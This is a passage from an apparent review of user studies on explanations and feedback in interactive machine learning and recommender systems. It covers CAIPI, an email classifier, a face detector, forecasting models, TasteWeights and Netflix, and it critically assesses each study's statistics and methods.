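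Teso and Kersting tested the method on pictures of clothes with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch revealed the type of clothing, but in the test pictures it was random. A neural network trained on the original pictures got 98% of the training pictures right but only 48% of the test pictures. Adding one copy of each training picture with a randomised patch raised test accuracy to 82%, and adding five copies raised it to 86%.

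This is strong evidence that the copies can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading clue. It is weaker evidence that they would work with real users, because the researchers simulated the corrections. Every training picture received a perfect correction, but no user would mark the patch in tens of thousands of pictures, and users would miss some irrelevant parts and mark some relevant ones by mistake.

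A correction may also barely change what the classifier relies on. In another simulation, two rules gave the right answer for every training picture, and the corrections favoured one of them. A classifier designed to use few features moved clearly towards that rule. One that spread its weight over many features hardly changed, because it could satisfy the corrections while still using both rules. A user of the second classifier would see much the same explanation after each correction and might reasonably stop making them.

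LIME's explanations are approximations that can differ from one run to the next. Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times for each prediction and kept the parts it highlighted most often. That makes the explanations more stable, but they can still be wrong about the classifier. The user may then correct a fault the classifier doesn't have, and retraining would not clearly reveal the mistake.

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), a longer account of CAIPI, Teso and Kersting warn that a barely trained classifier can produce arbitrarily bad explanations, which may confuse people. They suggest showing explanations only after several rounds. EluciDebug showed them from the start, when the sorter had seen only ten messages. Users found plenty to correct, removing an average of 7.4 of the sorter's ten original words. The best time to start showing explanations may depend on whether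 users know enough to recognise a bad reason.

Teso and Kersting also questioned 17 students who watched, but did not correct, a classifier as it learned to sort tiny black-and-white pictures. When the students saw no explanations, 35% believed that it had learned the right rule. The share was 65% when explanations came to highlight the right pixels and 12% when they did not. The students' confidence thus changed sensibly with the explanations. But they already knew the right rule, so the study shows that they could recognise it in an explanation. It did not test whether they could work out an unfamiliar rule or predict the classifier's mistakes.

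### Corrections that look right one at a time

Even when users can see accurately what each change does, they may improve the results they can see and make the rest worse. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied this with 25 people who had some training in machine learning. Each had a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, using about 6,460 words and phrases as features. Participants considered 56 features one at a time and decided whether to keep or remove each. Before deciding, they could see how the classifier would score on 100 reviews with and without the feature.

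On those 100 reviews, the average F1 score rose from .767 to .807. On 2,500 other reviews, it went from .774 to .763, which is not a significant change. Some words helped with the 100 reviews only by chance, so people who acted on the displayed scores were partly fitting the classifier to those reviews. They also relied heavily on their own sense of which words express an opinion. They removed about 28 features on average, and the displayed scores supported only half of those removals.

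Wu and colleagues then simulated users who followed various strategies, with three kinds of classifier and three sets of texts. Choosing features by hand brought no reliable benefit overall. It helped slightly when the classifier had 500 examples for training and tuning, and did harm when it had 5,000. EluciDebug fits this pattern, since its users began with ten labelled messages. A person's general knowledge about hockey helps the sorter much more when it has seen five messages on the subject than when it has seen thousands.

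These results apply to keeping or removing features in simple text classifiers, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that interactive correction fails in general. Their participants saw a score for each feature but no explanation of how the classifier combined them. In a study that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe, crowd workers saw LIME's explanations and removed words that should not have mattered to the topic. The classifier did better on new texts after each of three rounds. Its training data contained many accidental clues that people could recognise as irrelevant, much like the grey patches in the pictures of clothes. Corrections seem most likely to help when the user knows something that the classifier cannot learn from its training data.

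People are also better at some corrections than others. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report research in which people concentrated on the few features that differed most from their expectations, and were poor at setting exact weights. To drag a bar, users must judge an amount, whereas in CAIPI they only judge whether a part is relevant. An interface could use the simpler judgement and let the software choose the size of the change, but users would have less control over the effect.

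A misleading score is worse than a delayed one for someone trying to learn from corrections. If a person removes a word and the score rises, that looks like direct evidence that the word was making the predictions worse. This impression can easily be false, because a mail program can count correct predictions only among messages its user has labelled. It could hold back some of those messages from training and use them only for an occasional check, but someone who has labelled ten messages has very few to spare.

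## Experiments that separate seeing an explanation from giving feedback

The EluciDebug experiment could not separate the effect of seeing explanations from the effect of correcting them. A *factorial* experiment can, because it tests every combination of the two. In the simplest version, one group only sees explanations, one only gives feedback, one does both and one does neither.

With four groups, researchers can also test for an *interaction*, which here means that explanations make more or less difference to people who can give feedback:

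$$\text{interaction} = (\text{both} - \text{feedback only}) - (\text{explanations only} - \text{neither})$$

Each name stands for that group's average score. The result is zero if explanations change the score by the same amount with and without feedback. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* predicts that explanations will frustrate people who can see what needs correcting but have no clear way to correct it. If so, explanations should raise frustration more among people who can't give feedback than among those who can.

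Later experiments have tested this prediction and measured how feedback affects trust. They provide much less evidence about learning, because their systems did not use the feedback.

### Six versions of one email sorter

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) asked people to imagine having to sort their boss's email and to judge whether a classifier would help. The messages were about hockey and baseball, as in the EluciDebug experiment. The team ran the experiment twice, with 180 people each time. The classifier got 76.5% of the test messages right in the first run, after learning from 16 messages, and 94.4% in the second, after learning from 200.

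Each participant reviewed 20 messages with the classifier's predictions, using one of six versions of the interface. Three versions highlighted the three words in each message that had supposedly influenced the prediction most, and the other three highlighted nothing. In each set of three, one version took no feedback, one took instance-level feedback (confirming or correcting the label), and one took feature-level feedback (naming the three most useful words and the sport they indicated).

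The researchers told people who gave feedback that the classifier would learn from it after the twentieth message. It never did, but participants saw no further predictions, so they could not find out. This kept the classifier identical across versions, so any difference in people's opinions came from the interface. But nobody saw a correction take effect, which the cumulative-learning hypothesis requires.

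Participants then rated their agreement with several statements on a seven-point scale. These are the shares who agreed at least slightly after using the weak classifier:

| Explanations | Feedback | Would feel frustrated | Would trust it | Would use it | Understood its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 50% | 57% | 50% | 70% |
| No | Instance-level | 27% | 73% | 77% | 70% |
| No | Feature-level | 23% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
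| Yes | None | 73% | 30% | 37% | 57% |
| Yes | Instance-level | 62% | 38% | 38% | 69% |
| Yes | Feature-level | 48% | 45% | 48% | 66% |

Explanations increased frustration and reduced trust and willingness to use the classifier (p < .001 for all three). Feedback reduced frustration (p < .001) and increased trust (p = .015) and willingness to use the classifier (p = .025). The version with explanations and no feedback was the least popular.

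However, none of these measures showed a significant interaction. Explanations raised the share of frustrated people by 23 percentage points among those who gave no feedback and by 25 among those who gave feature-level feedback. So the least popular version seems to have had two separate disadvantages, and being unable to respond did not make the explanations more frustrating. In their comments, participants also blamed the classifier's mistakes more than the lack of a way to fix them. The paper gives a p-value of .094 for the interaction on frustration, but the reported test statistic (F = 0.06) corresponds to about .94.

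Two large effects cancelled out when people had both explanations and feature-level feedback, leaving 48% of them frustrated, compared with 50% of those who had neither. An experiment with only these two groups would have found almost no difference and missed both effects.

### Why the explanations were unwelcome

Smith-Renner and colleagues think the explanations drew attention to the weak classifier's flaws. They report that 81% of people who saw explanations thought the classifier wasn't good enough, compared with 26% of those who didn't see them. These shares don't fit the overall figure of 40%, so they probably include related complaints. The words people thought mattered also differed from the classifier's. Only 23% of the words they suggested were among the three it would have highlighted.

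The highlighting may have made the classifier look worse than it was. Smith-Renner and colleagues chose the words in each message with the largest difference in probability between the two sports:

$$|P(w \mid \text{baseball}) - P(w \mid \text{hockey})|$$

They describe this method as truthful to the classifier. But naive Bayes multiplies probabilities, so a word's influence depends on the ratio between its probabilities in the two sports. Suppose "game" has a probability of .050 in baseball messages and .040 in hockey messages, while "pitcher" has .006 and .0005. The difference is larger for "game" (.010 against .0055), so the method would highlight it first. But its ratio is only 1.25, while that of "pitcher" is 12, so "pitcher" influences the prediction much more. The method favours common words and can highlight a word that points to the other sport. Participants who complained about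 the highlighted words may have been partly objecting to an unsound explanation.

Seeing the highlighted words didn't make people more likely to feel they understood the weak classifier. On average, 64% of those who saw explanations agreed that they understood its decisions, compared with 72% of those who saw none, but the difference was not significant.

### A better classifier

With the strong classifier, people were much less frustrated, and neither explanations nor feedback made a significant difference to frustration.

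| Explanations | Feedback | Would feel frustrated | Would trust it | Would use it | Understood its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 7% | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| No | Instance-level | 20% | 70% | 83% | 80% |
| No | Feature-level | 20% | 63% | 67% | 83% |
| Yes | None | 23% | 73% | 80% | 97% |
| Yes | Instance-level | 27% | 77% | 73% | 90% |
| Yes | Feature-level | 10% | 83% | 90% | 97% |

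This time, explanations increased felt understanding, though the effect was only just significant. Explanations and feedback also interacted in their effects on trust (p = .004) and on willingness to use the classifier (p = .018). Among people who saw no explanations, those asked for feature-level feedback trusted the classifier significantly less than those who gave no feedback. Being asked for help with no reason given may have made them suspect that something was wrong.

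Smith-Renner and colleagues advise designers not to request detailed feedback without an explanation. Asking for feedback in words lowered trust when there were no explanations. The evidence that such requests help when paired with explanations is weaker, because the rise from 63% to 83% was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

After the experiment, the researchers also retrained copies of the classifiers on participants' feedback. Feature-level feedback raised the weak classifier's accuracy by 9.7 percentage points, and instance-level feedback raised it by 7.1. The strong classifier had less room to improve and gained 1.4 and 0.7 points, respectively.

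Explanations made almost no difference to these gains, less than 0.2 points in either experiment. They did lead people to suggest more words that the classifier already relied on. With the strong classifier, the overlap was 52% for people who saw explanations and 40% for the others. This may not have helped, since repeating these words gives the classifier little new information. Participants might have given different corrections if they had been able to see the results.

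### Expecting the classifier to fix itself

Most people expected the weak classifier to do better on another set of messages. The share was 76% among those who gave feature-level feedback, 59% among those who gave instance-level feedback and 47% among those who gave it no feedback to learn from. Feature-level feedback raised expectations significantly compared with no feedback. Explanations had no significant effect, although Smith-Renner and colleagues had thought that a system able to explain its mistakes might seem capable of reflecting on them, as a person would.

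Participants also predicted how the classifier would now label a message that it had got wrong earlier. These shares expected it to get the message right:

| | No feedback | Instance-level | Feature-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| With explanations | 43% | 86% | 73% |

This expectation was sensible for people who had given feedback but wrong for the others, because a classifier that receives no new information repeats its mistakes. But the prediction had only two possible answers, so the 53% average among people who gave no feedback is close to chance. Some participants may also have forgotten that the classifier had got this message wrong and assumed that it would be right, as it usually was.

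The reasons people gave are clearer evidence of a mistaken mental model. Of the 60 people who gave no feedback, 28% said that the classifier would learn by itself, and only 13% said that it had nothing to learn from. One participant wrote that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms". This is a reasonable guess, since many recommenders learn from what people click. Participants had also typed the correct label for every message for the researchers' use, and some may have assumed that the classifier received these labels too.

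Explanations may have helped correct this misconception. Among people who gave no feedback, those who saw explanations were less likely to expect the old mistake to disappear (43% versus 63%). Someone who has seen the classifier rely on an irrelevant word has a reason to expect it to do so again. With only 30 people in each group, however, this gap could easily be due to chance.

Expectations were also about the same for the weak classifier (an average rating of 5.2 out of 7) and the strong one (5.0), although feedback improved the weak one several times as much. An interface that asks for corrections could tell people how accurate the system already is and how much it could still improve. Otherwise, someone who corrects a good system may see hardly any change and conclude that it ignored their corrections.

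### Wanting control and using it

Nearly everyone in both experiments said that being able to give feedback would be important, with average ratings above 6 out of 7. Smith-Renner and colleagues point out that this doesn't show how often people would give it. Agreeing with a statement takes almost no effort, and few people in the Amazon survey described earlier had used the controls they had.

People also seem to have little interest in explanations in daily life. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, interviewed 21 people about low-cost systems in everyday use. The interviews suggested that people could often understand a system without an explanation, and that reading one did not seem worth the effort. When 14 people then kept a diary for two weeks, they wanted an explanation in only 7% of entries.

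EluciDebug's designers cited these results as a reason to let users correct explanations, so that users would gain something from reading them. Participants in the 2013 study of music recommendations had said they would pay attention to explanations only if doing so helped them control the recommender. Letting users make corrections could plausibly raise interest, but Bunt and colleagues attribute the low interest to effort, which making corrections could increase. Their study also did not compare systems with and without this feature. It may be sensible to want an explanation only 7% of the time, if those are the times when something has gone wrong.

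### Correcting a face detector

Giving feedback can also reduce trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, leaving out some faces and marking some objects that were not faces. Participants reviewed three rounds of 30 images. Everyone said whether the boxes in each image were correct, but only one group also corrected the mistakes, by deleting boxes and drawing new ones.

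The researchers told participants in this group that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and added a 45-second pause to make this believable. Regardless of what participants did, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. Every participant saw 18 mistakes in total.

In earlier psychology experiments, people trusted human decision-makers more when the decision-makers took their input seriously and less when they ignored it. Honeycutt and colleagues therefore expected that correcting a system would raise people's trust if the system improved and lower it otherwise. Instead, people who made corrections trusted the system less on average (F = 7.61, p < .01), by a little under half a standard deviation. They also gave lower estimates of its accuracy (F = 6.99, p < .01).

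Visible improvement did not detectably change this, although people noticed it. Those who saw accuracy rise were more convinced that the system was using their corrections properly than those who saw it stay the same, by about 0.7 standard deviations, but they did not trust the system significantly more. With roughly 25 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

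Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting mistakes made them more memorable. Participants could move quickly past an image the system got right but had to spend time on each one it got wrong. The extra work may also have annoyed them, particularly because it was compulsory. In most real systems, users can ignore a mistake that doesn't bother them.

The two groups differed in belief as well as in task, because only the people who corrected boxes thought the system was learning from them. In 2026, the same team separated these two factors in the first of three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. Some people corrected boxes and others only marked images as right or wrong. Within each group, the researchers told some people that the system would learn from their responses and others that it would not. The system's accuracy stayed at 80%.

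Participants' beliefs about learning had no significant effect on any measure. According to the abstract, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but in this experiment the effect on trust was not significant and the effect on estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance. The only significant difference was that people who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse. Judging from the test statistics, the gap in estimated accuracy was nearly as large as in 2020, so the experiment, with 107 participants, may have been too small.

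The experiment was not an independent repetition either, because Honeycutt and colleagues reused the 2020 data for two of the four groups: people who corrected boxes and expected the system to learn, and people who did neither. The interaction is calculated as the difference between these two old groups and the two new ones, so a change in the kind of people recruited could create an apparent interaction or hide a real one.

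### Whether the kind of task matters

For the other two experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues replaced the faces with extracts from history and computer science textbooks. A naive Bayes classifier chose each extract's subject and listed the five words that contributed most to that choice. The researchers had deliberately made it count "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as evidence for history. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and some also edited the list.

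| Experiment | People | Effect of feedback on trust | Effect of feedback on estimated accuracy | Estimated accuracy over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Lower | Lower | Depended on actual accuracy |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | Not significant | Not quite significant | Fell |
| Textbooks, same order for everyone | 144 | Not significant | Not significant | Rose |
| Textbooks, varied order | 94 | Not significant | Not significant | Rose |

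In both textbook experiments, participants thought the classifier was becoming more accurate, although it got 80% right in every round. Even those who gave no feedback, and had no reason to think the system was learning, perceived an improvement. The perceived improvement was much smaller when the order of the texts varied, so the order may have caused part of it in the first experiment. But because participants perceived some improvement in both experiments, users' reports that a system got better after their corrections are poor evidence that the corrections worked.

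Honeycutt and colleagues think the results for faces and textbooks differ because feedback on textbooks is more subjective. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so correcting it means fixing an obvious error. Choosing the five most relevant words takes judgement, and people may feel they are teaching the system to think as they do.

The experiments can't establish this, because the tasks differed in other ways. The textbook classifier gave reasons for its predictions, while the boxes showed only what the face detector had found. Feedback also had no significant effect on trust in the 2026 face experiment, which makes the contrast between the tasks less clear. People who named words for the weak email classifier rated it less accurate than people who gave no feedback did (p < .05), although naming words is also a matter of judgement.

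Those same people trusted the email classifier more, which seems contradictory, but the timing of the questions may explain it. Participants in the email experiment believed that the classifier was about to learn from their feedback. The statement about trust referred to using it in future, while the statement about accuracy was in the present tense, so they could have thought that it was poor now but would soon be better. People in the face experiment rated a system that had supposedly learned from them twice already and was still making mistakes.

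### Small adjustments to a forecast

People are also much more willing to use an imperfect system if they can change its output slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to forecast high-school students' performance on a maths test, and paid them more for accurate forecasts. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model, which they knew were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

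| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first study (288 people) | Chose the model, second study (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Change 10 of the 20 forecasts freely | 73% | – |
| Move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Move each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Move each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

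Nearly as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to two percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to ten, even though two percentiles is tiny compared with the model's average error. Those with the two-percentile limit changed forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. People seem to have wanted some control but cared little about how much they had.

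A third study, with 818 people, tested whether this lasted once they had used the model. Dietvorst and colleagues assigned participants a method for making ten forecasts, told them how well they had done, and then let them choose a method for ten more. Participants who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and thought more highly of the model relative to themselves. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of people who had not been able to adjust the forecasts. The comparison is complicated because the second group had not made forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how badly they might do.

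Adjusting a forecast gives participants only narrow control, because it changes one answer and leaves the model as it was. Participants received no explanation of how the model weighed its nine pieces of information about each student, and nobody tested whether they understood it better. Their higher opinion of the model is therefore a change in trust, and there is no evidence that a better mental model caused it.

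These participants also had no easy way to see which forecasts were wrong. Someone who lowers a forecast from the 60th percentile to the 58th can feel that they have improved it without ever learning how that student actually did. In the face experiment, people spotted each error themselves and had to repair it. This difference may be one reason control raised people's opinion of the forecasting model while correction lowered their opinion of the face detector.

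### When lower trust is the better judgement

Lower trust is harmful if it stops people from using a system that would do better than they would, as happened in the forecasting studies. In the second round of the third study, people who relied on their own judgement were wrong by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged and 17.9 for those who could adjust its forecasts by up to ten. The option to make small adjustments brought people's forecasts closer to the model's more accurate ones, even though the adjustments often made individual forecasts worse.

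In the email task, by contrast, people were much better than the weak classifier. They labelled 91% of the messages correctly and 1% incorrectly, and said they were unsure about the rest. The classifier could still have saved time, but a drop in trust was reasonable because letting it file the boss's email would have meant accepting a mistake in almost one message out of four.

Good judgement requires people to trust a strong classifier more than a weak one. Averaging the shares from the two email experiments gives a rough test:

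| | Would trust the weak classifier | Would trust the strong classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69% | 74% | 5 points |
| With explanations | 38% | 78% | 40 points |
| No feedback | 44% | 82% | 38 points |
| Instance-level feedback | 56% | 74% | 18 points |
| Feature-level feedback | 61% | 73% | 12 points |

People who saw no explanations trusted the two classifiers almost equally, although one made about four times as many errors. Those who saw explanations trusted the more accurate classifier much more. Explanations made people's trust more accurate overall, even though they reduced satisfaction with the weaker classifier. The experiments were separate and had different participants, but the gap between 5 and 40 points is much larger than chance would normally produce.

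Feedback seems to have had the opposite effect, though the evidence is weaker. It raised trust in the weak classifier and, if anything, lowered trust in the strong one, so people's trust in the two differed less. Part of the extra trust in the weak classifier was justified, since the feedback would have raised its accuracy to about 84% or 86% if the researchers had applied it during the experiment. But the weak classifier would still have been much less accurate than the strong one.

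For the face detector, the lower trust looks more like an error. Everyone saw the same number of mistakes, but Honeycutt and colleagues report that people who corrected the mistakes underestimated the system's accuracy. Correcting the mistakes gave them no new information about how often the detector was wrong, although anyone would have good reason to check a detector that is wrong one time in five.

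Knowing *when* a system will fail is more useful than having an overall impression of it, but trust ratings don't measure that knowledge. A person who understands the hockey classifier should trust it with a message about pitchers and check its answer on a message that contains none of the words it uses. To measure this understanding, researchers could ask participants to pick out the new messages that the classifier will get wrong, both before and after they have corrected it and seen the effect. A general rise in trust would not count as learning on this test. The distinction matters for commercial controls such as YouTube's feedback buttons and Instagram's editable interests, because if people value a control almost regardless of how much it lets them change, a company could win their trust with a control that does very little.

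## A music recommender that let users see and steer their friends' influence

TasteWeights recommended music based on what a person's Facebook friends liked. In *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders* (2012), Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues tested six versions of it on 267 people. Participants felt they understood TasteWeights better if they could see which friends had influenced each recommendation, or if they could adjust how much certain friends or artists counted. The researchers did not test whether participants actually understood it better. In a later study of a different recommender, the displays that people rated as most transparent were often not the ones they could use most accurately.

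### How friends' likes became recommendations

TasteWeights first compared the user's likes with those of each friend, and gave more weight to friends whose tastes overlapped more with the user's. It then scored each artist that the user had not already liked by adding up the weights of the friends who liked that artist:

$$W_{\text{artist}} = \sum_{\text{friends who like the artist}} W_{\text{friend}}$$

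Suppose Ana has a weight of 0.60, Ben 0.35 and Chloe 0.30. Only Ana likes a certain folk band, so it scores 0.60. Ben and Chloe both like a certain rapper, who scores 0.65 and comes first. If the user trusts Ana's taste and raises her weight to 0.70, the folk band moves ahead.

Users could also change the weights of their own likes, which all started at 0.5 because Facebook recorded that someone liked an artist but not how much. Lowering the weight of the Beatles gave less influence to friends who liked the Beatles, so everything else those friends liked dropped in the recommendations too. This effect was less obvious, since a user might expect fewer bands that sounded like the Beatles, but TasteWeights had no information about how bands sounded.

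The explanation was a graph of the user's likes, friends and recommendations. Clicking on any item showed its links to the others, so a user could trace the folk band to Ana, and Ana to the likes she shared with the user. The graph was sound because it showed the links that TasteWeights had used.

### Adjusting first and looking afterwards

In the original TasteWeights, people could change a weight and see the graph update. Knijnenburg and colleagues split this into two stages to measure the effects of control and explanation separately. In the first stage, participants adjusted the weights of either their likes or their friends, or skipped the stage. In the second, they saw either the full graph or just a list of ten recommendations. Combining the three control conditions with the two displays gave the six versions.

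The participants were adult Facebook users in the United States, recruited through Craigslist and the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. They needed at least five music likes that overlapped with those of at least five friends, so the results may not apply to people whose friends have very different tastes. After the second stage, they said which recommended artists they already knew, rated each out of five stars and filled in a questionnaire about TasteWeights.

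Because the controls came first, participants set the weights before they had seen any recommendations. They could not notice a bad recommendation, trace it to a friend and reduce that friend's influence, and they never saw what difference their changes had made. They had control through stating their preferences in advance, but no way to correct the system. Knijnenburg and colleagues recognised this and left scrutability to future research. They found that the benefits of the graph and the controls were additive, but users had little chance to combine the two because they appeared in separate stages.

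### From the interface to satisfaction

The researchers grouped the questionnaire answers into several scores and modeled how each affected the next. In the model, the graph and the controls both made people feel they understood TasteWeights better. People who felt they understood it felt more in control, those who felt in control thought the recommendations were better, and both of these feelings made them more satisfied.

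| What people reported | Questions | Example | Variation explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3 | "The recommendation process is clear to me" | 15% |
| Control | 4 | Disagreeing that TasteWeights "was very limited" | 31% |
| Recommendation quality | 5 | Liking the recommended artists | 51% |
| Satisfaction | 7 | "I can find better music using TasteWeights" | 70% |

Adjusting friends' influence raised users' perceived understanding by 0.58 standard deviations overall (p = .004). Adjusting likes raised it by 0.39, which narrowly missed significance (p = .063). Both effects were slightly reduced because people who had used the controls spent less time looking at the recommendations afterwards, and in the model less time predicted lower perceived understanding.

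The star ratings changed much less than the questionnaire answers might suggest. People who had adjusted their friends' weights gave the recommendations an average of 3.38 stars, compared with 3.27 from those with no controls and 3.15 from those who had adjusted their likes. Only the difference between the two kinds of control was clearly significant, so the ratings are weak evidence that control led to better recommendations.

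### What a structural equation model can establish

This kind of model, called a structural equation model, combines answers to several questions into a score for something researchers can't observe directly, such as felt understanding. It also estimates how strongly these scores depend on one another and on the interface. The researchers decide which scores may affect which others, usually drawing these effects as arrows. Software then finds the strengths that best reproduce the correlations in the data. The TasteWeights model fitted the data very well by the usual standards.

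A good fit doesn't show that the arrows point the right way. Suppose felt understanding has a correlation of .5 with felt control, and felt control has a correlation of .6 with perceived quality. If each causes the next, understanding and quality should have a correlation of

$$.5 \times .6 = .3$$

But these correlations would fit equally well if the chain ran backwards, with good recommendations making people feel in control and that feeling making the process seem clear. They would also fit equally well if feeling in control caused both of the others.

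The first step is more secure because the researchers decided who used which version. If people with the graph felt they understood more than people with the list, the graph is the likely cause. Assigning the versions also gives some evidence about the later steps. If the graph increased felt control only by increasing felt understanding, it should make no further difference among people who felt they understood equally well. But that check assumes nothing else affected both the answers about understanding and the answers about control. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting, and someone who was enjoying the experiment may have given high marks for everything. This may partly explain why the model accounted for 70% of the variation in satisfaction, which it predicted largely from other answers, but only 15% of the variation in felt understanding.

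A similar model of another recommender did not include users' sense of control. Tsai (2019), in *Controllability and Explainability in a Hybrid Social Recommender System*, studied software that suggests people to meet at academic conferences. It scores each person on similarities such as shared research topics and co-authors. Fifty graduate students used four versions: one with sliders for weighting the similarities, one with visual explanations, one with both and one with neither. Tsai and Brusilovsky also report this experiment in *The effects of controllability and explainability in a social recommender system*.

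In Tsai's final model, the sliders and explanations increased felt transparency, which improved perceived quality and then satisfaction. The model can't show whether felt control mattered, because Tsai removed the questions about control before fitting it. Those questions had too little in common to form a reliable score. Tsai still concluded that satisfaction did not depend on felt control.

The same model also had a negative arrow from explanations to perceived quality, although students' average quality ratings were slightly higher with explanations than without. The arrow showed only the direct effect, which excluded the benefit that explanations had through transparency. A designer who looked only at that arrow might wrongly conclude that explanations made the recommendations seem worse.

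### Whether people understood as much as they felt

The larger problem with the TasteWeights study is that people can agree that a process is clear while misunderstanding it. Someone who wrongly thought that lowering the Beatles would remove similar bands might still have found TasteWeights clear. The researchers could easily have tested for this, because the calculation was simple and they knew exactly how it worked. They could have asked participants which artist would move up if Ana's weight fell, much as AuPair's researchers asked which action would achieve a goal.

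Users probably gained some of the understanding they felt they had. People who adjusted their friends' weights learned that friends had different amounts of influence, which a plain list of artists did not show. Those with the graph could see who liked what. But the study can't show how much they learned, or whether they could have used it to fix a bad recommendation.

Participants who saw the graph also reported already knowing more of the recommended artists, although the graph did not affect which artists TasteWeights recommended. Knijnenburg and colleagues suggest that a friend's name may have reminded participants of an artist, for example because they had heard that friend play an album. They also acknowledge that participants may have felt they ought to know a band if all their friends did. A short quiz on the artists could have distinguished real recognition from conformity.

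### Displays that felt clear and displays people could use

Tsai and Brusilovsky (2019), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations for Similarity-Based Recommendations*, compared people's opinions of explanations with how well they could use them, and concluded that the display people prefer may not be the one they perform best with. Tsai's dissertation gives results for ten displays from this research. Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in information science, saw explanations of why the software had suggested five conference attendees. Using only these explanations, they ranked the five from most to least relevant. They then rated the display on several qualities, including transparency.

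Each kind of similarity had a basic display and an enhanced one that added a feature people had liked in an earlier study. The ranking score is 100% for a perfect order and falls quickly with mistakes. For example, swapping two adjacent items reduces it to 60%.

| Similarity explained | Display | Ranking score | Felt transparency (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of publications | Word cloud | 43% | 3.37 |
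| | Word cloud and bar chart | 61% | 3.92 |
| Research topics | Radar chart and table | 97% | 3.64 |
| | The same with two word clouds | 70% | 4.00 |
| Co-authors | Network | 66% | 3.66 |
| | Network with lines of varying thickness | 52% | 3.91 |
| Shared bookmarks | Venn diagram | 93% | 3.71 |
| | Venn diagram and list | 91% | 3.80 |
| Location | Map | 95% | 3.15 |
| | Map with place labels | 95% | 3.05 |

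The bar chart improved both the ranking score and perceived transparency. With word clouds added to the radar chart, the ranking score fell sharply (p < .001), while perceived transparency rose slightly but not significantly. The maps had the lowest transparency ratings, yet people made almost no mistakes with them. Perhaps the maps seemed to explain little because distance is so simple, or because people didn't consider distance a good reason to recommend someone. In an analysis that combined three of the ranking tasks, the correlation between perceived transparency and ranking score was only .10.

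People did have some idea of how well they had done. Their ratings of their own success correlated with their actual scores at .43. Asking people about a specific task may therefore be a better way to gauge their understanding than asking whether a system is clear.

The basic displays used data from one conference and the enhanced displays used data from another. Tsai did this so that people could not reuse what they had learned, but the second set of attendees may have been harder to rank, which makes it less certain that the word clouds caused the drop. The task also tested how well people could read an explanation and gave them no controls, so we can't tell from it whether they could have steered the recommender.

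The later experiment with 50 students included controls, but measured understanding only by questionnaire. Sliders alone raised the average transparency rating from 4.2 to 4.8, while explanations alone raised it to 5.7. Unlike the TasteWeights participants, these students could move a slider and see the list change, which may have taught them something. But being able to change a system may also make it seem clearer without teaching people anything.

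In *User Feedback in Controllable and Explainable Social Recommender Systems*, Tsai and Brusilovsky looked for signs of these students' mental models in the reasons they gave for choosing possible academic advisers. One student who had sliders chose someone with the "second highest relevance when co-authorship similarity is set to 10". The student knew how to get a particular ranking from the software, which is functional knowledge, but didn't say how the software measured co-authorship similarity.

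The researchers ran all the students' reasons through a program that scores writing style from word choice. With sliders alone, students' wording sounded more in charge but less analytical than with the other versions, although these differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Tsai and Brusilovsky suggest that sliders may encourage quick decisions, because people can set a slider and choose whoever ranks first. The program could not check whether the students' statements about the recommender were true.

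### What people believe about Netflix and TikTok

Most people learn about recommenders from commercial services, which show users much less than TasteWeights did. For *Exploring Mental Models for Transparent and Controllable Recommender Systems*, Ngo, Kunkel and Ziegler (2020) interviewed ten people who had used Netflix regularly for at least a year. Participants looked for a comedy, tried to indicate on Netflix that they had disliked it, and drew a picture of how the recommendations worked.

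All the participants described the same four steps: Netflix collects data, builds a profile of the user, compares users or films, and then makes recommendations. This is a reasonable outline of how many recommenders work, but participants were confused about the details. One drew Netflix as a monster with a film on every tentacle. Another thought it used Facebook to find out what her friends had watched, which would have been roughly right about TasteWeights. Ngo and colleagues call such beliefs "mystification". The researchers could tell when a belief lacked evidence, but they could not check it against Netflix's software.

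Many participants felt they had little or no control, although they knew about the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The researchers had recruited four of them because they used the buttons often. Ngo and colleagues partly blame ideas participants borrowed from Amazon, whose explanations refer to what other customers bought. Someone who thinks Netflix works like Amazon may feel unable to influence it, since they can't change what other people watch. The four-step outline doesn't help much either, because it doesn't show how much a thumbs-down counts compared with, say, watching half a film.

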